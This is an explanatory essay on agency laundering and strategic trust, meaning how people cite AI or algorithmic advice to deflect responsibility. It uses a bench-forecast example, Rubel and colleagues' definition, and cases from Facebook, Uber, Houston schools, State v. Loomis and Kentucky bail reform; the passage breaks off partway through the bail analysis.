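# Agency laundering and strategic trust: do people shift responsibility to AI systems for decisions they could make alone?

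## Advice, responsibility and blame: the concepts needed

People who have the authority and knowledge to make a decision alone often ask an AI system first. The usual explanation is that they expect its advice to improve their decision. Another is that they can shift some of the blame to the system if the outcome is bad. Psychologists were already studying both reasons in advice between humans decades ago, and moral philosophers have long debated what makes someone responsible for an outcome.

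Suppose a sales manager at a small garden bench company forecasts each quarter how many benches it will sell, and the workshop builds that number. She knows her customers, has ten years of sales figures, and doesn't need anyone's approval for her forecast. This spring she writes down 100, then opens the company's forecasting software. Its AI model predicts demand of 140, and she submits 130. The company sells 105, leaving 25 benches in the warehouse. When her director asks why, she tells him that the system had predicted 140.

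That may be an honest account of her reasoning, or it may be a way to end the conversation.

### Advice and delegation

The software in this case is an AI advisor, which recommends a choice to a person who makes the decision and could have made it alone. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice as communication about a future action that is intended, or appears intended, to guide that action when someone faces a decision. The advisor may know more than the decision-maker, but need not. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) studies the same arrangement, in which the AI supplies predictions or explanations and the human makes the final decision.

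Delegation means letting the AI system make or carry out the choice. The manager would be delegating if she switched on an option that sent the software's figure straight to the workshop. Baines and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, a system that acts on its own unless a human overseer overrides it. If the software submits 140 on Friday night unless she changes the figure, that is closer to delegation than to advice, because the order goes ahead without her doing anything. A manager who clicks "accept" every quarter without looking has in practice delegated the decision, even if the software is formally only an advisor.

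Both arrangements differ from work that no person could do without the machine, such as screening thousands of card payments a second for fraud. Someone who relies on a machine for that isn't giving up a decision she could have made herself, so we can infer little about her motives from her reliance. The bench forecast is different because the manager already had a number.

### What "responsible" can mean

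When the director asks who is responsible for the surplus, he could mean several things. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses them to trace the sources of disputes about it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, draws on her work and on a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship, a court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the losses. Four senses of the word are enough for the manager's case.

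One sense of responsibility comes from having a role. A captain is responsible for the ship's safety before anything has gone wrong, and the job requires him to look out for bad weather and plot a course around it. The manager is responsible for her forecast in the same way, and she remains responsible for it when she uses the software.

Another sense of responsibility is having caused the outcome. The captain's drinking is a key part of any explanation of the wreck. The manager's 130 and the software's 140 are both key parts of the explanation of the surplus, since she would have submitted 100 without the software's figure. A machine can be a cause, just as a storm can. But causing an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility.

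Capacity covers both the ability to act otherwise and access to the relevant information. Rubel and colleagues note that a captain who drank because of extreme clinical anxiety might have lacked the capacity, even though he caused the wreck. Missing information can also be an excuse. If a faulty data feed had counted last year's sales twice and the manager could not have noticed, she would have some excuse for trusting the 140, but a limited one, because she also had her own figures and estimate. People who could have decided alone usually did have the capacity, so "I had no way of knowing" is a weaker excuse for them than for someone who depends entirely on the machine.

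The last sense is answerability, which means being open to a justified demand to explain one's reasons. Rubel and colleagues argue that a person who had the role, caused the outcome and had the capacity is morally responsible for it, in the sense that others may fairly ask her to account for what she did. The software cannot give that account for her. If an autopilot brings a ship through a storm, they write, we may be impressed or relieved, but it would be inappropriate to respect or admire the algorithm, or to resent it when it fails. So "the system had it at 140" is at best the start of an answer. The director can still ask why she moved three quarters of the way towards a figure so far from her own. If she brought the software in so that he would not ask, she is doing what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, which is obscuring one's own responsibility by bringing in a process,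 person or system, and so escaping the demand for an account.

Some philosophers worry about a harder case, the responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. The surplus of benches is not a plausible example, because the manager had the relevant role, her own figure and the final say.

None of this determines how responsible she feels or how responsible others hold her. She may feel little responsibility for the surplus while the director blames her for all of it. The reverse also happens. Psychologists can measure both with questionnaires, but neither rating establishes whether she is responsible. Rubel and colleagues take from the philosopher Marina Oshana the point that a person does not become morally responsible because others regard her as responsible. But someone who hopes to share blame depends on other people's judgements.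 She needs a blamable advisor, one that others will be willing to blame if she follows its advice and it fails.

### Two reasons to take advice

The idea that people take advice partly to share responsibility predates current AI systems. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave people low, medium or high levels of training on a judgement task in which some judgements mattered more than others. Participants then took a test without feedback but with advice available. They all took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, and the amount increased with the gap in experience, as one would expect if they wanted to be accurate. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that they appeared to be sharing responsibility where errors were risky.

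They proposed a further component, a reluctance to reject help altogether, because even experienced participants took some advice from novices. This reluctance looks more like courtesy than a reason to seek advice, and it is unclear how far it applies to software, which cannot be offended. The two motives that matter for the manager are accuracy and shared responsibility.

The evidence for the second is indirect. Harvey and Fischer inferred it from a doubling in how much advice people took, but people may also have taken more advice because they try harder to be accurate when a judgement matters, and combining two opinions is a sensible way to do that.

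Later research has done less than one might hope to separate them. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020, about four fifths of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, a participant answers numerical questions, sees an anonymous peer's opinion and revises her answers. She has no position in an organisation, no director and no future with the advisor, and she can lose at most a small payment. These conditions are unlikely to reveal a motive that depends on having to face someone afterwards, so failing to find one there would prove little. The review also reports that people seek less advice when they fear that asking will make them look incompetent, so consulting someone can damage a reputation as well as protect it.

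People show strategic trust when they follow an AI's advice partly because they expect this to spread the blame, whether or not they believe the advice. The manager might think 110 is the most likely figure and still submit 130.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Strategic trust involves some calculation, but a person can also come to feel less responsible without calculating anything, simply because another party has a part in the task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the idea comes from research on emergencies. In the 1960s, the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing while a man murdered a young woman, Kitty Genovese, in New York, and this report prompted the research. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, write more cautiously of neighbours who "were thought to have heard her cries".

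Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students at New York University sit in separate rooms and discuss their personal problems over an intercom. The other participants each student heard were recordings. One of them mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students believed that they alone could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. Darley and Latané measured whether, and how fast, each student left the room to get help.

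| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Sought help before the voice cut out | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups are small, but the drop is steep. It also means that extra bystanders may not raise the chance that anyone acts. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, compared with 85% for one person alone.

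Darley and Latané offered several explanations: the duty to help is shared, the blame for failing to help is shared, and each listener can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with it. Similarly, the manager may feel that checking the order book is no longer entirely her task, expect to take only part of the blame, or assume that the software has already allowed for the customer who cancelled. Only the expectation about blame comes close to strategic trust.

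Applying this finding to AI requires two cautions. First, Darley and Latané inferred how responsible people felt from who acted and how quickly, rather than measuring it. The students reported that the presence of others had made no difference to their behaviour, so either they were unaware of the influence or they did not want to admit it. Those who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and sweating palms, and the researchers' impression was that they had never decided to do nothing, which fits an unplanned process. Second, the students had not chosen their fellow listeners and believed them to be people, whereas the manager opened the software herself. Whether software dilutes responsibility as a person does needs separate evidence.

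### Measuring what people do with advice

Compliance is how far the final decision follows the recommendation. For a yes-or-no decision, researchers can count how often people end up with the recommended option, though they need to know the first choice as well, since someone who already agreed with the advice has not been moved by it. For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

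weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the manager this gives (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 30/40 = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the software, and 1 that she adopted its figure. In the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, people moved on average about a third of the way towards the advice, so the manager moved more than twice as far as usual. The measure can't be calculated without a first estimate, so it couldn't have been used if she had opened the software before forming a view. Her forecast would then probably have been even closer to 140, since people who have not made their own estimate end up closer to the advisor's, according to the review.

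A high weight is not in itself a mistake. Suppose that her errors and the software's are independent and that neither leans systematically high or low. The combination with the smallest expected error then gives the advice a weight of

(variance of her errors) / (variance of her errors + variance of the software's errors)

If the two are equally good, that is 0.5. If the variance of the software's errors is a third of hers, it is 0.75, which is the weight she gave it.

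Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one would have decided correctly alone. With estimates, over-reliance is a matter of degree. Actual sales were 105, so her first figure was off by 5 and her final one by 25. Had the company sold 150 benches, the same weight of 0.75 would have cut her error from 50 to 20. The weight of advice measures how far she moved, not whether moving was wise. A single bad quarter doesn't show that moving was unwise, because an advisor that is better than she is on average will still sometimes be worse.

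People make two kinds of error with automated systems. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the manager raises her forecast to 130 although the order book in front of her shows that a large customer has left. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the software also flags unusual drops in orders. One month it fails to flag one, and the manager misses it because she no longer reads the order book line by line. Omission errors are harder to find in the records because there is no recommendation to compare with what she did.

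### Why compliance does not reveal the motive

Three hypothetical managers all start at 100, see the software's figure of 140 and submit 130. The first has followed the software's record for years and thinks the software is better than her own judgement. The second is tired, has no firm view and picks something near the number on the screen. The third privately expects about 110 and wants to be able to blame the software if things go wrong. All three have a weight of advice of 0.75 and end up with the same surplus.

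There is evidence for the first two kinds of manager. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI to their own confidence, the AI's expressed confidence and its overall accuracy, and came close to the best possible strategy. They also suggest that people who work with complex industrial or military systems they do not fully understand may resort to relying on the AI indiscriminately. Either kind of manager could show high compliance without thinking about blame.

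A researcher can't identify the third manager from the final number alone. One option is to ask her for a private forecast after she sees the advice, reward her for accuracy, and promise that the director will never see it. If she writes 110 in private and submits 130, belief in the software cannot explain the difference. Another option is to keep the advice and its accuracy the same, and vary only whether the director will learn what the software recommended. A manager who follows the advice out of belief or tiredness should submit the same forecast either way. If she moves closer to 140 when the director will learn of the recommendation, she is responding to him.

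## What agency laundering is

If the forecasting manager submitted a higher figure when her director would see the software's recommendation, that would show that she had his reaction in mind, but not that she had done anything wrong, since people may reasonably care how a decision will look. According to Rubel and colleagues, the wrong occurs later, when the director wants to know why she chose 130 and her use of the software keeps him from finding out.

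The term "agency laundering" comes from money laundering. A criminal with too much cash to spend unnoticed can pay it into a business that takes cash, such as a car wash, so that it looks like the business's earnings. Similarly, a person can involve a committee or a computer in a decision she would rather not explain, so that the committee or computer appears to have made it.

### Five conditions and a stacked committee

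On Rubel and colleagues' definition, a person or organisation launders its agency when all of the following are true:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It makes sure that something else (a process, a person or a machine) is part of the cause of what happens in that area.
3. It presents this other thing, openly or by implication, as having qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
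4. It thereby hides how large its own part in the outcome was.
5. As a result, it fails to account adequately for events that it is responsible for.

In their example, a department chair at the invented Cheese State University controls the curriculum and wants to get rid of phlogiston studies. Phlogiston is a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. She could cancel the courses herself, but that would enrage the colleagues who teach them. So she hands the curriculum to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogiston teachers complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

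All five conditions hold. The curriculum is hers to decide, and the committee's vote is part of the reason the courses disappear. Appointing a committee implies that its members will weigh the evidence fairly and might surprise her, although she knows they won't. Her colleagues see the vote but not her plan behind it. If they want an explanation, they will ask why she set up a committee, because that is all she seems to have done. Her actual reasons never come up.

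The chair has also deceived her colleagues, which is wrong in itself, but Rubel et al. think she has committed a deeper wrong. By keeping her colleagues from demanding her reasons, she avoids having to answer for her decision, even if cutting phlogiston studies was the right decision. On their view, being responsible consists in being answerable in this way.

A variant called Democratic Chair shows why the definition needs the fifth condition, even though someone who hides her part in a decision will usually explain it badly too. This chair also wants phlogiston studies gone, and she knows that any full committee will vote that way because the subject has so few supporters. But she appoints a committee because she believes that departments should govern themselves. The committee still helps to cause the result, looks neutral and draws attention away from her, so the first four conditions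 plausibly hold. The fifth does not, because when her colleagues ask why she gave the decision to a committee, her honest answer is complete. Both chairs foresaw the result equally clearly, so foresight alone does not turn delegation into laundering.

### Facebook and Uber

In 2017, reporters at ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system offered a category called "Jew hater", which was drawn from what users had written in their profiles and had more than 2,200 members. The system rated the group as too small for an effective advertisement and suggested adding others, such as "Second Amendment". The reporters added several anti-Semitic categories, and Facebook approved their advertisement with minor changes. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, responded that "we never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

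Rubel and colleagues believe Sandberg but still call this a clear case of laundering. Facebook earned money from narrow targeting and saved money by not paying people to check the categories. It owed the public an explanation of that choice, but talking about what algorithms had generated directed attention to the software. Users had typed the offensive words, but as with the committee, the fact that others acted badly doesn't settle what Facebook had to answer for. The case is less clear than they suggest. Nobody doubted that Facebook had built and run the system, so it's debatable how far the company hid its part, though Sandberg's answer didn't explain why there was so little supervision.

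Rubel and colleagues draw a closer comparison from Uber, which used two similar kinds of prompt to keep its drivers working. One kind reminded a driver that she was close to her goal for the shift, such as $50, or offered her the next passenger before she had dropped off the current one. Some drivers and critics found this manipulative. But Uber's role was visible, and a spokesperson had told the *New York Times* that the prompts were meant to encourage driving. Rubel and colleagues therefore don't count this kind of prompt as laundering, though they would reconsider if the app had something like an addictive hold on drivers.

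The other kind predicted surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges when passengers outnumber drivers. A driver might go to Times Square on New Year's Eve because the app predicted a surge, then find ordinary fares, partly because other drivers had followed the same prompt. The prediction looked like a neutral report about conditions outside the company. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge fares, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the surge, and announcing it made it less likely. A driver who believes the market was responsible has no reason to ask Uber why it sent her there.

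### The Houston teachers

Public bodies can launder agency too. Rubel and colleagues give the example of the Houston school district, which scored its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), student performance, which the district measured with EVAAS wherever it could, made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and over three school years it "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them. SAS, the company that sold the model, kept its algorithms secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. If a teacher found an error, the district would not promptly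 correct it, because changing one score meant running the whole analysis again.

The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that student progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, and cite the American Statistical Association's observation that most studies find that teachers have only a marginal effect on student scores. So a dismissed teacher was told she was ineffective, even though her score could not establish this and she could not examine the calculation behind it.

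The secrecy makes this a strong case of people being unable to demand reasons. The case is weaker evidence that the district hid its own role, because the district had written value-added scores into its contract renewal policy and set targets for removing people. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, though the court thought the record indicated otherwise. If the district's denial was false, it was playing down the software's role, not its own.

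The court allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that the district had violated their right to due process, meaning fair procedure, and it thought the evidence amply supported that claim. Rubel and colleagues go further than the ruling when they write that the court agreed the district had violated this right. After the ruling, the two sides settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

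### State v. Loomis

*State v. Loomis* is their example of a court avoiding laundering. Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates on a scale of one to ten how likely people with a similar history are to reoffend. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its measures. The report also included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

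The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment tools, which together suggested to him that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed 11 years in total, six of them in confinement, out of a possible 17 and a half. When Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, the judge replied that he had used it to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote for the state's supreme court that the scores had not been "determinative", because independent factors also supported the decision. The court let the sentence stand.

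Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering. The supreme court barred trial judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to support any use of the scores with independent reasons. A judge who follows these rules remains answerable. Rubel and colleagues add that if the trial judge had written only that he agreed with the COMPAS report, he would have laundered his agency, even if he had privately thought the case through.

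Their verdict treats two courts as one, though. The supreme court wrote its rules after the sentencing, so they cannot show that the trial judge gave a full account at the time. He did give several reasons, which counts in his favour, but one of them was the tool, and he used it in ruling out probation. He later said that the scores had made no difference, but nobody else can check that, and he may not know himself whether it is true. Rubel and colleagues accept that he may have been inventing his own reasons for a conclusion that COMPAS had already produced. They answer that he would then have hidden the tool's part in the decision and not his own, so the definition of laundering would not apply. That may be right, but his account would still be a bad one, because Loomis would not know why he went to prison.

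It is also unclear how much the rules constrain judges. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin told reporters that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal. In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably, and wrote that judges may consider the scores but not rely on them. Justice Abrahamson, also concurring, wanted judges to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. Her requirement comes closest to addressing laundering as defined here, because it gives a defendant reasoning to question.

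### The manager and her director

The forecasting manager had the authority, and she let the software's prediction of 140 influence her, raising her own figure from 100 to 130. She therefore meets the first two conditions, as does nearly everyone who takes advice from an AI system at work. When she tells the director that the system had predicted 140, she implies that its figure was worth following and leaves out that she had written down 100 and chose 130 herself. This could be laundering, or just a short answer given in a corridor, depending on why she changed her figure.

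Suppose she moved because the software's forecasts had been better than hers for years. Then "the system had it at 140" is a short version of her actual reason. Like the democratic chair, she has to justify her decision to trust the other party, and she can do that by showing the director the software's record. This is ordinary reliance, even if she misread the record, a mistake the director can discover by asking.

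Now suppose that she privately expected to sell 110 and wanted something to blame if sales were poor. In this case, she is laundering her agency. The director hears the same sentence and infers that she believed the figure. If sales are poor, he may ask the software company what went wrong with its model, but he won't ask her why she had the workshop build 20 more benches than she expected to sell, because he doesn't know that she did.

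Unlike the chair with the stacked committee, she did not know what the software would recommend. Her case would be closer to the chair's if she wanted a full warehouse for reasons of her own and opened the software because she knew its spring figures ran high. Chatbot users can do something similar by rewording a question until they get an answer that suits them and then citing only that answer. But if she had already settled on 130 and would have submitted it whatever the software showed, the software had no effect on the figure. Citing it would be a lie about her reasons, and the definition of laundering would not cover it.

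The tired manager who picks a number near the one on the screen is being inattentive rather than hiding her reasons, since she has hardly any. *The Decision No One Authored* distinguishes control, which concerns a person's relation to how a system operates, from authorship, which concerns her relation to the values and standards behind the resulting action. The tired manager had control, since she could have typed any figure, but little authorship. If she admits that she didn't think about it, the director has good reason to be annoyed and knows why. If she says that the system had it at 140, he will assume that she weighed the figure, and he will ask about the software when he should ask about her attention.

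### Whether laundering requires intent

The tired manager may not mean to hide anything and may just say the first true thing that comes to mind. Whether she has laundered her agency depends on whether laundering has to be deliberate, which Rubel and colleagues leave open. They don't mention intent in their five conditions, and they say that inadvertent laundering appears compatible with the definition. Yet when they explain the Democratic Chair case, they say that the chair's committee is not a sham constructed so that she can avoid accounting for her actions, which suggests that purpose is what counts.

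The two can be reconciled. The stacked committee's purpose matters because her colleagues need to know it and don't. If someone carelessly left out an equally important fact, her colleagues would be just as unable to ask about it. So intent affects how much we should blame the person, but not whether her colleagues can ask.

Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, published in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that laundering often happens by accident and even through kindness. Someone who runs a decision system wants to explain it to the people it affects, so she describes it in human terms. For example, a bank employee might tell a rejected applicant that the algorithm looked at his history and decided he was too risky. He then thinks the decision belongs to something he can't argue with, when people at the bank chose the data and set the cut-off, and he could have asked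 them to justify both. Johnston concludes that explanations can help show who is responsible, but only if they don't shift agency to the machine. The mechanism is plausible, but it would take an experiment to show how often such wording stops people from asking for a justification.

A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) sees a similar danger in giving AI systems formal moral or legal status. He warns that even limited personhood would formalise a way to avoid responsibility, which he calls "responsibility laundering", because people could then say that the bot did it. The misdescription would be in the law rather than in one employee's choice of words.

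Institutions can also lose track of responsibility without anyone lying. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost when a public body uses AI systems whose moral status people dispute. They reject the idea that AI makes this inevitable, since someone decided which system to buy, what records it would keep and who would check it. They want to show that designs that allow ethics sinks are negligent. Negligence seems the right word for much unintended laundering. The bank employee, for example, could have said "we" instead of "the algorithm", and her employer could have trained her to do so.

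Intent also affects how easily the laundering can be corrected. A manager who launders agency by accident can correct it as soon as the director asks a better question, but one who did it deliberately will probably try to avoid that question too.

### Strategic trust

Strategic trust has no settled definition in the literature. Here the term refers to the hope of spreading the blame, a motive that makes sense only if machines can in fact take some of it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that people rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Delegating, however, goes further than taking advice.

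Strategic trust is about why someone complies, and laundering is about the questions others can no longer ask once that person has complied. Either can occur without the other in the manager's case.

| Why she submitted 130 | What she tells the director | Strategic trust? | Laundering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software has a better record than she does | "It had 140, and it usually beats me" | No | No |
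| She was tired and stayed near the number on the screen | "The system had it at 140" | No | Yes, if it can be unintended |
| She expected 110 and wanted cover | "The system had it at 140" | Yes | Yes |
| She expected 110 and wanted cover | "I expected 110, but I didn't want to be wrong on my own" | Yes | No |

Few people would admit to their boss that they followed a system's advice to protect themselves. But a doctor might tell a colleague that she ordered a scan mainly because the software had recommended it and she didn't want to defend ignoring it. Because she has been entirely open about her reason, the colleague can object to it or ask the hospital why it punishes doctors who overrule the software.

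Strategic trust and agency laundering also require different evidence. An experiment can detect strategic trust by varying what the director will see. To detect laundering, a researcher would have to examine the explanation given afterwards and what the listener could learn from it. An increase in compliance alone does not show that anyone avoided a question about the decision.

### Bias laundering, masking and people as cover

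The programmer Maciej Cegłowski said in a 2016 talk that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias". Rubel and colleagues illustrate the idea with software that predicts crime. If the police have patrolled black neighbourhoods more heavily, their records will contain more crime from those neighbourhoods. A mathematically neutral program trained on the records will then send officers back there, and its neutrality makes the result look fair. Rubel and colleagues regard bias laundering as one kind of agency laundering, which can hide many other wrongs, including some that discriminate against no one, such as the surplus of benches.

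Their definition probably does not cover every case, though. A police chief might explain openly why he bought the program, what data it uses and who may challenge it, without realising that the data are skewed. The program's biased results would still look neutral, but he would not have kept anyone from asking about his decision.

Masking, a term from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, means deliberately using data mining to discriminate while hiding that intention behind the system. An employer who doesn't want to hire mothers, for example, might have software rank applicants by gaps in their careers. Unlike laundering, masking requires an intention to discriminate. Masking can be part of laundering when the employer also presents the ranking as neutral and so avoids justifying whom he hires.

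In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, a later version of their argument, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) add that agency can be laundered through a person. A company might have someone approve a system's decisions but give her too little time or training to catch mistakes. When something goes wrong, attention turns to her instead of to why the company designed the job that way. A manager who has to approve 400 forecasts in an afternoon may be the person her employer uses to avoid responsibility, even while she tries to blame the software.

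### Objections to the account

One objection is that "laundering" is only a metaphor and adds nothing to the analysis. In 2019 Rubel and colleagues said they did not mean the term metaphorically, or at least no more so than people do when they talk about money laundering. By 2021 they accepted that it is a metaphor and defended it as a quick way to convey the idea. The change makes little difference to their analysis, which rests on the five conditions and would be the same under another name.

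A harder objection is that the concept duplicates wrongs we already recognise, such as deception, secrecy or neglect of duty. Rubel and colleagues reply that someone can launder while fulfilling her other duties. Facebook may have done nothing wrong in building its advertising system but still failed to give an explanation it owed. The reply works well against neglect of duty but less well against deception. The manager who expected 110 says nothing false, but she knowingly leaves the director with a false belief, and many people would call that deceiving him. The concept adds something mainly where nobody deceives on purpose, as with the bank employee, or where secrecy keeps people from asking questions they already have, as in Houston.

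The account also depends heavily on the word "adequately" in the fifth condition. Rubel and colleagues say that a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions, reasons and actions in terms that others can understand. That rules out the stacked committee but doesn't settle how much detail is enough, which is the question in the disputed cases. For example, it is unclear whether a judge can just list three reasons or must also say how much weight each one had. The standard probably has to vary with the stakes. A man facing years in prison is entitled to more than the two sentences a director can reasonably accept about surplus benches.

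The director also faces an obstacle, though a much weaker one than the Houston teachers did. Neither the teachers nor their district could see the algorithms. The director is free to ask why the manager moved so far from her own figure, but it doesn't occur to him because he doesn't know she had written down 100. He could find out by asking what her forecast was before she opened the software, and a company that records that figure every quarter makes this kind of laundering much harder.

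## Why someone might follow advice they doubt

The manager who privately expected to sell 110 benches but submitted a forecast of 130 may have acted sensibly from her own point of view. If her director blames her less for an error she shares with the software than for one she makes alone, she can be better off following advice she doubts, even if doing so is worse for the company. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much doubt she might set aside for this reason, but it is not evidence of how people behave.

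### A threshold for following advice

Suppose the manager must decide whether the workshop should build an extra batch of benches. The software recommends building it, and she thinks this advice is right with probability q. If she wrongly builds the batch or wrongly decides against it, she loses L, perhaps part of her bonus. Her director also blames her, which adds a loss of B if he disregards the software when judging her.

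If she follows the software and it is wrong, she escapes a share s of the blame and bears (1 − s)B. If she overrides it and it was right, she bears an extra share o, so (1 + o)B in total, because the director can ask why she ignored good advice. Her expected costs are

following: (1 − q) × [L + (1 − s)B]

overriding: q × [L + (1 + o)B]

Following is cheaper for her when

q > [L + (1 − s)B] / [2L + (2 − s + o)B]

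If s and o are both zero, the right-hand side is 0.5 whatever L and B are, so she follows the software when she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. She then expects the same blame for either error, so fear of blame doesn't make her more compliant.

Now let L = 1, B = 4 and s = o = 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.30. If she gives the software a 35% chance of being right, following it has an expected cost of 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, and overriding it has an expected cost of 0.35 × 7 = 2.45. Because following has the lower expected cost, she orders the batch even though she thinks it probably won't sell.

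| Situation | L | B | s | o | Follows if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software does not affect blame | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Following removes blame and overriding adds it | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Following removes blame | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Overriding adds blame | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Her own loss matters more than blame | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Consulting the software adds blame | 1 | 4 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |

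In the last row, the director thinks that a manager who needs software to forecast bench sales isn't doing her job. The manager then rejects some advice that she thinks is right, for example when q is 0.52. The threshold is below 0.5 whenever s + o is greater than zero. So she might follow advice she doubts even if the director dislikes her consulting the software, provided he would dislike it more if she ignored a correct recommendation. The sizes and signs of s and o depend on how observers judge people who take advice from AI.

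The blame motive changes her decision only when q lies between the threshold and 0.5. If she is 80% sure that the software is right, she follows it regardless of blame. In the model, a recommendation can raise compliance either by persuading her, which raises q, or by lowering the threshold. To observe the second effect alone, a researcher would need a recommendation that gave people no new information about the facts.

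### Bail in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a 2011 change in Kentucky's bail rules to study how judges respond to a recommendation added to a prediction they already have.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant and telephones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide on bail. The judge can require the defendant to post money before leaving jail. Albright calls it lenient bail when the judge requires none. In the period she studied, the officer also calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges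 heard the level but not the score. This statistically weighted checklist was much simpler than a current AI system.

From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the score was still calculated the same way. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

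The legislature wanted judges to be more lenient. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. The system recommended leniency for scores below 14, whereas a cut-off that matched judges' existing practice would have been 4. The recommendation therefore reflected the legislature's preference and gave judges no new information about the defendant.

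Albright's model of the judge compares two costs. Requiring money may keep the defendant in jail, which has some cost to the judge. Lenient bail may be followed by a missed court date or a new arrest, and then the judge's reputation suffers. The judge requires money when

(probability of misconduct under lenient bail) / (probability of detention under money bail) > (cost of detention) / (cost of misconduct)

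Judges already had the risk levels, so the new rule should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. But if a judge suffers less for a defendant's misconduct after following a recommendation, the right-hand side rises and fewer defendants have to post money. The reduction in what the judge suffers corresponds to s in the manager's case.

The judge's errors are not equally visible, though. As McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have come to court. If needless detention costs the judge L but brings no blame, the threshold for following a release recommendation becomes

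q > [L + (1 − s)B] / [2L + (1 − s)B]

where q is the chance that the defendant will come to court and stay out of trouble. With L = 1 and B = 4, the judge has to be 83% sure before releasing someone without cover, and 75% sure when s = 0.5. Either way she thinks that release is probably right. So judges who respond to cover in Kentucky need not be following advice they disbelieve. They may be acting on a belief that they had previously been too cautious to act on.

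### What changed after June 2011

Albright analysed more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. To keep the cases comparable, she excluded offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests. She then compared the change in lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, an increase of about half from a base of 31%.

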